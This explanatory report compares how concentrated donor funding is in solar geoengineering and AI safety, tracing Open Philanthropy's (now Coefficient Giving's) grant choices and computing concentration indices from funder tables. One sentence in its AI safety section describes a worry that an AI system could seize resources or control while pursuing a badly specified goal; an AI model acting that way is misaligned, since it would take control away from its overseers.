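# Donor concentration in solar geoengineering and in AI safety: a comparison

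## What are these two fields, and why compare who pays for them?

Solar geoengineering is a set of proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back to space. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The two fields share almost no science, but they have a similar financial history. For years, few governments or established foundations would fund either, and a handful of wealthy donors did. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has funded both. Critics of each field complain that donors have too much say in it. Comparing the two may help separate what is true of large donors generally from what is specific to one technology.

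### Solar geoengineering

References to solar geoengineering go back to the 1960s. Scientists also call it solar radiation management or modification (SRM) or, more recently, sunlight reflection methods. The Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen gave it some standing in 2006 by calling for research, but it stayed on the fringes of climate science for several more years, as Talati recounts in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (2025).

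The leading proposal, stratospheric aerosol injection, would put fine reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Large volcanic eruptions do something similar, and Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption temporarily cooled the planet. The second proposal, marine cloud brightening, would spray sea salt into low clouds over parts of the ocean so that they reflect more light, as ships' exhaust already does by accident. *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, reports robust evidence that a globally coordinated deployment could lower average temperatures. Most of that evidence comes from climate models, and it is better for stratospheric aerosols than for clouds. The Royal Society estimates that keeping the planet about 1°C cooler would require injecting roughly as much sulfur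 dioxide every year as Pinatubo released in 1991.

Stratospheric particles would mask warming while carbon dioxide kept building up and acidifying the oceans. The particles last about a year at most, so someone would have to keep replacing them for decades, perhaps centuries. If they stopped, the masked warming would return within ten or twenty years, which could be too fast for many ecosystems. The particles would also speed up ozone destruction. Average global rainfall would drop more than if emissions cuts had produced the same cooling, and current models cannot predict with confidence which regions would suffer. The models do indicate that injecting particles in only one hemisphere could shift tropical rainfall a long way, so a country acting alone in its own interest might seriously harm others.

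Much of the opposition is to the research itself. Opponents fear that voters and politicians who believe in a technical fix will put less effort into cutting emissions, a problem known as "moral hazard", and that harmless experiments will lead step by step to deployment. Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker answered both fears in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, a 2021 essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. They argued that more than a dozen field experiments on ocean iron fertilisation, a scheme to draw down carbon by feeding algae, reduced policymakers' interest in it. They also pointed out that the United Kingdom funded three solar geoengineering projects, let them end in 2014, and kept cutting its emissions throughout. Survey experiments in several countries found that people who read about climate intervention became, if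 anything, slightly more worried about warming.

The British example is less convincing now, because in 2025 the UK government began paying for a much larger programme that includes outdoor experiments. That doesn't prove there was a slippery slope, since the programme came a decade later and through a new agency, but it is no longer possible to argue that the research stopped. The evidence on moral hazard holds up better, although Bodansky and Parker concede that governments may react differently from survey respondents, and that nobody knows what Britain would have done if the subject had never come up.

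Governments have funded some work on solar geoengineering. In 2015, Open Philanthropy's *Governance of Solar Radiation Management* reported that most of the little money it found for governance work came from public bodies, with NASA and the CIA among the funders of relevant projects. Government spending surged in 2012 but had fallen almost to zero by 2017, according to SRM360's *SRM Funding Overview*, and as late as 2024 no country had a national research programme, according to Harvard's Salata Institute (2024). SRM360 suggests that philanthropy tends to step in where governments find it harder to justify the spending to their publics.

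An official might have been afraid of the kind of political trouble that two American experiments ran into, though neither posed much physical danger. Harvard's SCoPEx project would have released a few kilograms of material from a balloon, less than an ordinary flight emits. Sámi leaders in Sweden objected even to a test of the equipment, and Harvard gave up the project in 2024. The same year, the city council of Alameda, California, which had learned late of a University of Washington experiment, stopped the team from spraying sea salt off the deck of an old aircraft carrier.

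### AI safety

The boundaries of AI safety are in dispute. On the simplest definition, the field includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that this definition fits poorly with how people and organisations in the field talk. The donors who built the field mostly understand it more narrowly, as preventing catastrophe from very capable systems, and a good deal of work on AI's present-day harms goes on in separate communities.

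One worry about AI is that a system could seize resources or control while pursuing exactly the goal its designers gave it, because they specified that goal badly. Open Philanthropy's 2015 survey, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, makes clear that this could happen even if the system understood what people want. Deliberate misuse, for weapons or surveillance, is another concern.

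AI safety has three main branches. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what their makers intend, to understand how they work internally, and to keep them under human control. Evaluation means testing models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or biological research that could help someone build a weapon. The nonprofit METR exists to do this testing. Policy work, much of it done at think tanks, deals with what governments and companies should require.

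Universities were slow to take up AI safety, partly out of embarrassment. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute outside academia about 25 years ago, and until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. (Transformer is a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.) In 2015 that institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each ran on about $1 million. The same year Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants, and about 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million. Not all of them can have been good, but money was evidently scarcer than willing researchers.

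By the time computer science departments became interested in AI safety, many could no longer afford the work. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. The best models were closed to outsiders, and even a fast conference took three months to publish a paper. Safety research became concentrated in AI companies and nonprofits. US federal agencies had little interest in it, so the nonprofits turned to private donors.

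Cari Tuna, who with Dustin Moskovitz supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, has a general explanation for such gaps. She says in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that governments answer to voters and businesses to shareholders, and that in AI there is a commercial incentive to make systems more capable but no matching incentive to make them safe. Tuna is a donor explaining why donors matter, which is a reason for caution, but the history above fits her account reasonably well. Governments have since begun to fund AI safety. The US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation now run a joint programme, and the UK's AI Security Institute has a pooled fund for alignment, the part of technical research concerned with AI systems' goals.

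### The main payers

Critics and insiders largely agree on who funds solar geoengineering. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) gives the fullest ranking. SRM360 is a nonprofit close to the field, and one of its founders, Peter Irvine, researches solar geoengineering at the University of Chicago. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who Funds and Who Pays* (2026) is a report from opponents of the technology. Both reports list Quadrature and Open Philanthropy among the leading sources of funding.

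Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was the main private backer in the early years and helped to start Harvard's research programme, but now ranks tenth. The Simons Foundation, founded by a hedge-fund billionaire, funds natural science and excludes social science. The Quadrature Climate Foundation, set up by the founders of the investment firm Quadrature Capital, has also favoured physical science and ranks equal with Simons. Coefficient Giving ranks seventh. The UK government is the largest public funder, mainly through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The investors in Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli start-up developing a reflective particle to sell to governments, rank above all of these funders.

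The best public guide to AI safety funding is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which comes from a small funder and relies partly on estimates. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder by a wide margin. It mostly directs money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, whose fortune comes from Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz became its second donor in 2026. Longview Philanthropy advises other rich people on their giving and directs much of it. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the company OpenAI, has announced a programme for what it calls AI resilience, but by November 2026 it had not published a list of grants.

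The AI companies pay for safety research mainly by employing people to do it. They also give some money away. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined Tallinn and several foundations in backing a research fund, which the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

### How the money works

Donors who want research on a neglected subject often find too few people to fund. They can respond with field-building, which means funding fellowships, training, meetings and new organisations to create a community of researchers or policy specialists. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how this happened in AI through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A field-building grant has longer-lasting effects than a grant for a single study, because the people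 it brings in go on to choose topics, train students and advise officials.

Regranting means passing a donor's money through another organisation, which picks the final recipients. Musk's $10 million reached AI researchers this way, through the Future of Life Institute. In solar geoengineering, a 2017 grant combined regranting with field-building. Open Philanthropy awarded $2 million to the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative through the Environmental Defense Fund, partly to support a new research fund for modelling the effects of SRM across the developing world, according to Good Ventures' *Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative* (2017). Such money passes through several organisations before it reaches a scientist. Talati, Buck and Kravitz (2025) warn in *How to address solar geoengineering’s transparency problem* that recipients of regranted money may not know its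 original source, and they want regranting organisations to disclose both the original donors and the recipients.

Funding concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from few sources. The simplest measure is the share that comes from the largest one or two funders. The Herfindahl index includes every funder, and is calculated by squaring each one's percentage share and adding up the squares. With ten funders at 10% each, the index is 1,000. If one has 91% and the other nine have 1% each, the index is 8,290. With only one funder, it reaches its maximum of 10,000.

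Regranting makes any such figure hard to interpret. Moskovitz's money reaches AI safety through Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, a new pooled grant round. Coefficient also supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants of its own. A tally of grantmakers would count four payers, although one fortune funds all or part of each. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people separate budgets from which each can approve grants, so a field can draw on very few fortunes and still have a fair number of people deciding where the money goes.

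### Why the comparison is worth trying

Solar geoengineering is a small field compared with climate policy, as AI safety is compared with AI development, so one donor's preferences can have a large influence on either. The two fields were once similar in size, but solar geoengineering now draws tens of millions of dollars a year and AI safety at least hundreds of millions. A mistake in either could harm people everywhere, most of whom have no say in the research. The donors also made their money in similar industries. Gates, Moskovitz and Tallinn made theirs in software and the internet, and Simons and Quadrature in finance.

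The two fields also draw similar complaints, even from people who want the research to go ahead. Talati and colleagues worry that private money will concentrate expertise in a few elite institutions with connections to the funders. Transformer describes AI safety funders and researchers who share a few buildings in a few cities, and a risk that a handful of ideas will dominate as a result. Neither account shows that donors have distorted anyone's findings. But sympathetic observers of two unrelated fields raised nearly the same objection, which suggests that the pattern of funding is part of the reason.

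Talati has drawn her own parallel, warning that AI ran ahead of its governance while solar geoengineering still has time. However, she compares solar geoengineering with the AI industry, and AI safety is a response to that industry. This is the largest difference between the two cases. Companies will build more capable AI whether or not any philanthropist pays for safety research, and the same companies employ many of the safety researchers. Solar geoengineering has almost no market. One start-up, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits" for releasing balloons of sulfur dioxide, and Stardust's intended customers are governments. A donor to solar geoengineering research may therefore be helping to create the technology, which is harder to say of someone who pays to test a model that a company has already built.

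## Why did one foundation back AI safety heavily and solar geoengineering lightly?

Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. By 2014 its staff were comparing global catastrophic risks, which they defined as risks bad enough to change humanity's long-term course for the worse. Solar geoengineering and AI were both strong candidates for funding, with geoengineering slightly ahead. Two years later AI was a top priority, while geoengineering got occasional grants. The reasoning the foundation published during this period explains most of the change but omits one important step.

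### Geoengineering's early lead

Coefficient Giving's staff looked into geoengineering because they had read about it in the press and because an expert panel, the Copenhagen Consensus on climate, had rated it highly. In *Geoengineering Research* (2013), they counted about $11 million a year in worldwide funding for projects with a significant solar component, and thought they had probably missed some. They thought research would be valuable even if the technology didn't work, because it would be very useful to learn that stratospheric aerosols would fail, or do more harm than good, before a government tried them in an emergency. They left open how likely the research itself was to do harm, by weakening support for emissions cuts or by leading gradually to deployment.

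*Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, written by staff member Alexander Berger in June 2014, compared the risks by their importance, how much attention others already gave them, and whether money could make a difference. Berger put biosecurity (pandemics, bioterrorism and dangerous biological research) first, geoengineering second and AI third, and guessed that AI would get less money than the other two. Most AI researchers seemed unworried about very powerful autonomous systems, and he was inclined to defer to them, although he had not seen any of them publish a rigorous case for their view.

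Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, added a note to Berger's post saying that he rated AI considerably higher. He thought the stakes could justify the work even if it was unlikely to achieve anything. He also suspected that the experts had never looked at the problem, rather than having looked and found nothing to worry about.

Who disagreed with whom mattered a good deal because Open Philanthropy had deliberately given a few people great influence over its choice of causes. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a 2016 Open Philanthropy essay, Karnofsky compared the foundation to a hedge fund or venture capital firm, where a change in the leaders' worldview can change what the firm invests in. The foundation backed AI safety heavily and solar geoengineering lightly in good part because Karnofsky changed his mind about AI and had the authority to act on it.

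### The case for governing solar geoengineering

Meanwhile, the foundation's interest in geoengineering had narrowed towards governance, meaning the laws, treaties and codes of conduct that might control research and deployment. In its 2015 investigation, Open Philanthropy guessed that the world spent less than $10 million a year on governing SRM, and found very little private philanthropy. Actual spending was probably well below $10 million, because the earlier count of $11 million covered science too, and only two of the projects in it were explicitly about governance.

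Open Philanthropy described four ways in which the world could handle SRM badly:

- Governments might use it too little or too late, when it could have safely limited extreme warming.
- They might use it too much or too soon, and cause serious side effects.
- They might start and then stop abruptly, which would bring the warming back fast.
- They might fight over it, especially if one state went ahead alone.

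Better governance ought to help in all four cases, so a donor could pay for it without deciding whether anyone should ever use the technology.

The strongest objection the staff found was a "slippery slope" argument, that research attracts funders and supporters as it grows, and that they make deployment more likely. Open Philanthropy judged that the four scenarios outweighed this risk. It did not estimate how likely research was to lead to deployment, and the scenarios don't really answer the objection. They are reasons to want good governance if SRM is coming anyway, whereas opponents worry that paying people to prepare for SRM makes it more likely to come. The foundation may still have been right, since a few workshops seem unlikely to create a powerful lobby, but it did not make that argument until later.

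### What changed in 2015

In March 2015, Open Philanthropy again put biosecurity first. It placed geoengineering and AI in the second tier, along with geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids, and work that cut across several risks. It called both geoengineering and AI "thin" fields, meaning few people or organisations worked on them.

For most of the second tier, the staff wanted generalists who would look for good grants across several fields. Geoengineering was the possible exception. They found it promising and would consider a specialist if an outstanding candidate turned up. However, the field was so small that a specialist would have to solicit proposals from people who were not looking for money, and Open Philanthropy was unsure "how wise or efficient" that would be. This seems to conflict with what Berger had written nine months earlier, that scientists were keen to do geoengineering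 research but lacked the funding. Both could be true if the shortage of applicants was in governance. Geoengineering was still ahead of AI at this point, because the foundation was close to making a geoengineering grant and was waiting on AI.

It was waiting to see what followed from a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit, had held in Puerto Rico in January. For years Karnofsky had assumed that experts must have strong arguments against worrying about AI, since so few of them endorsed the worry. He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning, who told him that their colleagues mostly took no interest in the subject but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. He expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how humans could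 lose control of advanced AI, and was surprised when it was well received and the criticisms seemed weak. After the conference, he no longer believed that a strong refutation existed, though he acknowledged in his 2016 essay that the open letter published afterwards was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom.

Musk gave $10 million straight after the conference, which at first gave Open Philanthropy a reason to hold back, because the field might no longer need another donor. The Future of Life Institute offered researchers $6 million of it in a first round. Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of their technical advisers and now the head of Anthropic. They concluded that there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover, and added $1,186,000, as they explained in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). This was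 the first formal call for AI safety proposals aimed at mainstream academics, and the staff also wanted to build the field by not discouraging talented applicants. Musk's gift thus provided the foundation with a pool of applicants, whereas in solar geoengineering it had expected to have to find them itself.

By September, Karnofsky (2015), in *Open Philanthropy Project Update*, had raised AI's priority. He wrote that interest in the field and the number of projects were growing, so the field might now need a full-time specialist. For the next six months, the foundation's priorities among catastrophic risks would be hiring for biosecurity and investigating AI more deeply. Karnofsky left geoengineering out of the new plans and did not explain why.

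Karnofsky's case for AI, which Open Philanthropy published in 2016, helps explain the difference in funding. He put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10% or more, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He argued that this made AI an outlier in importance, even after a heavy discount for uncertainty. He also admitted that AI offered few grants that were ready to make and would take up a lot of staff time. A very similar difficulty had made the foundation hesitate over geoengineering, but it went ahead with AI anyway. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky assigned one programme officer to AI full-time and committed much of his own time and that of another senior colleague. Catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity would get one-off grants at most.

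Thinness therefore can't explain the choice. Karnofsky's estimate of the stakes explains most of it, and personal networks probably explain some of the rest. Most organisations working on AI risk, like the foundation's staff, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In its disclosures about the 2015 grant, GiveWell said that the head of one applicant, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Karnofsky considered these connections an advantage in a field where a clumsy donor could do harm, but he also listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. By contrast, the foundation knew geoengineering mainly through interviews with scholars.

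### The solar geoengineering grants

The first grant went to the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative (SRMGI), now called the Degrees Initiative. The Royal Society, the Environmental Defense Fund and the World Academy of Sciences had started it in 2010 to bring people from developing countries into decisions about SRM. It took no position for or against the technology. Its previous funders seemed unlikely to renew, and Open Philanthropy doubted that anyone else would give as much, so in July 2015 it granted $500,000 over two years. The budget was $230,000 for staff and consultants, $145,000 for seven regional meetings from the Caribbean to South-East Asia, $90,000 for follow-up to those meetings, and $35,000 for outreach, including at United Nations negotiations.

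Open Philanthropy acknowledged that funding governance work carried risks. The work might build more support for SRM than it deserved and make its use more likely whether or not it was beneficial, or it might lead to excessive restrictions on research. Scientists and officials in poorer countries might have better uses for their time. The foundation could also damage its own reputation by getting involved in such a controversial subject, even without supporting the technology. It decided that none of these risks was serious enough to stop the grant. By the time it published the explanation, it had already chosen to concentrate on biosecurity and AI, and it warned that any follow-up would depend on how much time staff could spare from those priorities.

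Five more grants are on Good Ventures' own list, *Showing grants tagged "Solar Radiation Management"*.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | SRMGI | $500,000 | Regional meetings and staff |
| May 2016 | American University | $76,234 | One meeting of a governance working group |
| December 2016 | Harvard University | $2,500,000 | Founding a research programme |
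| March 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $776,095 | Fellows and meetings on governance |
| September 2017 | SRMGI | $2,000,000 | General support, including a research fund |
| October 2021 | Degrees Initiative | $7,000,000 | General support over three years |

The six add up to about $12.9 million. SRM360 credits the foundation with $16.7 million, so the list is incomplete. Open Philanthropy also supported a new organisation led by Shuchi Talati, one of the field's more prominent critics of donor influence, whose warnings about private money appear earlier.

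The Harvard grant was a departure for Open Philanthropy because it supported a programme that included scientific research. Seven months earlier, in *American University — Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment* (2016), the foundation had argued that building capacity for governance was unlikely to lock the world into using SRM, and had distinguished this from paying for scientific research. Harvard's plans included computer models of the ozone layer, laboratory tests of particles and instruments for flights in the stratosphere, as well as work on governance and grants open to sceptics. Gates and the Hewlett and Sloan foundations were also founding funders. Open Philanthropy (2017) conceded that the grant might make harmful deployment more likely and that Harvard might not need the money, but predicted with 80% confidence that it would consider the grant a success in ten years. That period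 is nearly over, and Harvard has abandoned its main outdoor experiment. The foundation is the only judge of the grant's success and set no public standard for it.

AI grants were larger from the start. By October 2016 the foundation had given about $7.5 million to work on AI risk, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). That was about thirteen times what it had given to solar geoengineering. Of the AI money, $5.5 million was for a new centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The UCLA money in the table was for Edward Parson, a law professor, to hire one or two fellows for three years, publish papers and hold meetings on climate engineering. Parson and a colleague later received a much larger grant, $1,536,222, for two fellows to do much the same work on AI, according to Longterm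 Wiki's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*.

### How much the comparison can show

This looks a little like a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control give a treatment to only one of two similar groups. In March 2015 the foundation considered both fields thin and gave them similar priority, but only AI safety then got a committed lead donor. AI safety is now much the larger field, though in 2015 it was, if anything, the smaller. Its two main institutes had about $2 million a year between them, while the foundation had counted $11 million for solar geoengineering.

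Open Philanthropy's funding explains only part of the gap between the two fields. The foundation chose AI safety partly because the field was already growing, so some of the later growth would have happened anyway. Musk's gift and the 300 applications it attracted came before any large commitment from Open Philanthropy.

The fields also diverged for reasons that had little to do with philanthropy. AI systems became far more capable, and companies that wanted to sell them hired safety researchers. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 case for AI, Karnofsky already worried that well-funded laboratories might do all the relevant work and make his grants unnecessary. Solar geoengineering had no product that millions of people used and, until recently, hardly any investors. The publicity it got often came from protests against experiments.

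Solar geoengineering funding grew even without a lead donor. The Heinrich Böll Foundation reports a dramatic peak in philanthropic giving in 2024 and 2025. Chalmin (2026) also writes that funding took off in 2025, in *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, an update for campaigners against the technology. SRM360 counts $77.5 million in commercial investment by the end of that year, almost all of it in Stardust. A committed donor in 2015 might have brought this growth forward by several years or might have provoked the opposition sooner, but the comparison can't show which.

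The foundation's effect is easier to trace in solar geoengineering than in AI safety. SRMGI was running out of funders in 2015, and Open Philanthropy's money helped it carry on. The 2017 grant helped pay for SRMGI's modelling fund for developing countries. According to the Degrees Initiative's *World’s first SRM social science research programme for the Global South*, that fund has since supported more than 150 scientists in 22 countries and was responsible for the first such projects in Africa, South America and several other regions. The recipient is describing its own success, and another donor might have stepped in. But the grants led to the scientists' work in only a few steps, and there was no boom in the technology at the time that could explain the result instead. There is therefore better evidence that a modest donor created SRM research in much of the developing world than that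 a large one created AI safety.

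## How concentrated is the money in each field?

Solar geoengineering is a small enough field that a few people can try to list every payment made for it, and SRM360 has attempted this for the years since 2007. The best figures for AI safety cover only two years, one of which is forecast.

### Who has paid for solar geoengineering

SRM360 counts $267 million in funding for solar geoengineering through 2025. Philanthropy supplied 38% of it, governments 33% and commercial investors 29%. The field received $214 million of the total in 2021–2025, compared with $19.1 million in 2011–2015. Funders have publicly committed another $154 million for 2026 onwards. About two-thirds of that is philanthropic, and nearly all the rest comes from the UK government.

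Past spending and future commitments together produce this ranking:

| Funder | Type | Spent and committed ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Stardust's investors | Commercial | 75.0 |
| UK government | Government | 64.2 |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | Philanthropic | 50.0 |
| Simons Foundation | Philanthropic | 50.0 |
| US government | Government | 26.5 |
| Australian government | Government | 22.6 |
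| Coefficient Giving | Philanthropic | 16.7 |
| LAD Climate Fund | Philanthropic | 10.1 |
| German government | Government | 10.1 |
| Bill Gates | Philanthropic | 9.7 |

These ten account for about 80% of the money, though the first row is a group of investors. Awz Ventures put $15 million into Stardust in 2023, and a wider set of investors added $60 million in 2025.

Simons, Quadrature and Coefficient Giving supplied just over half of the philanthropic money through 2025, or $51.6 million. Quadrature has committed another $34.7 million and Simons another $29.4 million, while the figures imply only about $1 million more from Coefficient.

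According to SRM360's *SRM Funding* (2026), its staff collect data from public grant databases, tax filings and press releases, and ask funders and recipients to confirm or correct the amounts. They leave regranted money out of the totals to avoid counting it twice. When they know only the combined amount that several funders gave, they divide it equally among them. They exclude organisations that do only a little work on SRM, and related ideas such as thickening sea ice. The totals are probably too low, and they depend on many judgement calls by SRM360. In *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?*, SRM360 discloses that its board includes senior staff from the Degrees Initiative and from Reflective, a nonprofit that carries out and funds SRM research.

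SRM360 corrected one of those judgments in November 2026, when it removed $9.1 million that it had credited to a German research institute, because most of the money had paid for other work. It also reclassified $3.7 million from University of Chicago donors as past funding instead of future commitments. The two changes imply a total of about $262 million through 2025. If the German money was public, which seems likely, the split becomes roughly 40% philanthropic, 30% government and 30% commercial, and Germany drops out of the top ten. Combined philanthropic spending and commitments stay at $203 million.

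### Why other counts differ

In a study for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Jared Sanborn and J. P. Sapinski found $128 million in payments of known value between January 2020 and September 2025, and they think the real amount is at least three to four times higher. That would be roughly $380 million to $510 million, around twice SRM360's estimate for nearly the same years.

Some of the difference comes from how the two groups collected their data. Sanborn and Sapinski used only public sources, starting from a search of news articles, and just 13 of the 43 funders they identified had published any amounts. SRM360 could fill many of those gaps by asking. Sanborn and Sapinski also counted all $56 million of ARIA's grants when the agency awarded them, including $12.5 million for a refreezing project, whereas SRM360 assigns most of the UK's money to 2026 and later. Sanborn and Sapinski stopped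 collecting data a month before Stardust announced its $60 million.

None of this explains multiplying the total by three to four. Sanborn and Sapinski had amounts for 64 of the 185 grants and other payments they found. Tripling the total assumes that the other payments were about as large on average, but they were probably smaller, since ARIA and Quadrature, two of the biggest funders, publish their amounts. SRM360's figures can fill the largest gaps: about $21 million from Simons, Stardust's first $15 million, up to $10 million from the LAD Climate Fund, and $14 million from a British research council. Adding these brings the total to about $188 million. It seems unlikely that the remaining donors gave the nearly $200 million more needed to reach even the lower estimate, since that is almost twice all the philanthropic money SRM360 has found since 2007.

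Sanborn and Sapinski also object that SRM360 sometimes counts a whole grant when solar geoengineering was only part of its purpose. The German correction shows they were right in at least one case.

Older counts disagree too. *Funding for solar geoengineering from 2008 to 2018*, by Necheles, Burns and colleagues, lists projects that had received at least $100,000. It shows annual funding rising from a little over $1 million in 2008 to a little over $8 million in 2018. Government funding peaked in 2014, and private funding jumped in 2016, largely because of Harvard's new programme and a governance initiative at the Carnegie Council. David Keith, who co-wrote the paper, was a leading recipient of the money. Harvard's Salata Institute later put the total for 2008–2021 at about $95 million. SRM360's figures imply only about $53 million through 2020, and the extra year in the Salata total probably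 doesn't account for the gap.

Estimates agree more closely on where the money comes from. The German Environment Agency's *The Research & Funding Landscape of Solar Radiation Modification (SRM)* covers 59 projects that began between 2007 and August 2024, and finds that about 71% of the funding was private. SRM360's combined figure for philanthropy and investors is 67% before the November correction and about 70% after it. The figures match partly by luck, since the German count ends before both ARIA's grants and Stardust's second round. Still, two groups using different methods both found that at least two-thirds of the total was private. Governments funded more projects than private funders did, 37 against 20, but most of the government-funded ones were small academic studies.

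### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund lists what each of the main grantmakers gave in 2025 and what it expects each to give in 2026:

| Funder | What it is | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Good Ventures | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
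| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pool of more than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn's money, joined by Moskovitz's in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Pooled grant round | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent grants | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
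| Four smaller funders | BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | 7 | 33 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

The 2026 column is much less reliable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has published its recommendations for its main round, so its figure is fairly reliable. Longview's $200 million comes from recruitment material that Longview has since taken down. Astralis had raised a little over $60 million of its planned $100 million by August. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's guess, based on the foundation's statement in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Some of those grants may also fall outside what most of the other funders consider AI safety, because the programme covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people.

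Manifund also runs a database called Trace, which lists $3.5 billion in AI safety grants going back to 2007. That is about thirteen times the funding SRM360 has found for solar geoengineering over almost the same period.

### Checking Coefficient Giving's figures

Coefficient Giving is so much larger than the other donors that any error in its figure matters more than errors in all the rest. Its $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two funds in its public grant list. The Navigating Transformative AI fund gave $324.3 million. The other fund gave $85 million and covers global catastrophic risks more broadly, so some of its grants may have little to do with AI.

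Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) supports the general scale. It reports more than $1 billion in giving across all causes, and an increase in technical AI safety funding from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. It also suggests that the public list is incomplete, since it says Coefficient's technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025, while the list shows only 189 for the whole AI fund. In September 2026, Coefficient put its 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $351 million, also more than the list shows for that fund. The list also changes, with the broader fund's 2025 total falling from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks.

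These problems partly cancel out, since the list omits some AI grants and Manifund's total includes some grants for other risks. Coefficient was the dominant funder in 2025, with 67% of the field's funding if one counts only the $324.3 million from the AI fund and 72% if one counts both funds.

The $1 billion figure for 2026 is harder to defend. Coefficient has allocated that sum to all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. By November, the public list showed about $287 million for the year from the two funds. It omitted at least three large grants: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to the nonprofit Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding them brings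 the total to about $527 million, which is above the 2025 level but only a little over half of $1 billion, with two months left in the year.

### How the two fields compare

The Herfindahl index for AI safety funding in 2025 is about 5,400. Almost all of that comes from Coefficient, whose 72.2% share, squared, contributes 5,218 points. Longview's 10.6% share contributes 112, and all other funders together contribute fewer than 80. Based on expectations for 2026, Coefficient's share would fall to 54% and the index to about 3,300.

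The nearest equivalent for solar geoengineering is the $203 million in philanthropic money spent and committed, which gives an index between about 1,300 and 1,500. Quadrature and Simons each account for 24.6% of the money, and each adds 607 points to the index. Coefficient's 8.2% adds 68, and the LAD Climate Fund and Gates together add about 48, for a total of roughly 1,330. About a third of the money comes from donors smaller than Gates. They add almost nothing if they are all tiny, and about 160 points if each gave nearly as much as Gates.

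Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, which is easier to picture.

| | Solar geoengineering, philanthropy | AI safety, 2025 | AI safety, 2026 expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $203 million | $566 million | $1,852 million |
| Largest funder's share | 25% (two tied) | 72% | 54% |
| Two largest funders' share | 49% | 83% | 67% |
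| Herfindahl index | 1,300–1,500 | 5,400 | 3,300 |
| Equivalent number of equal funders | about 7 | fewer than 2 | 3 |

Of the two fields, only AI safety now has a single dominant donor. If either Quadrature or Simons withdrew, solar geoengineering would lose about a quarter of its philanthropic money. If Coefficient had withdrawn from AI safety in 2025, the field would have lost nearly three-quarters of the listed money.

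Solar geoengineering looks even less concentrated when governments and investors are included. The index for all $421 million spent and committed is a little under 1,000, even if Stardust's investors count as one funder. The same calculation isn't possible for AI safety, because nobody has a comparable tally of what companies and governments spend on it.

### How much the timing matters

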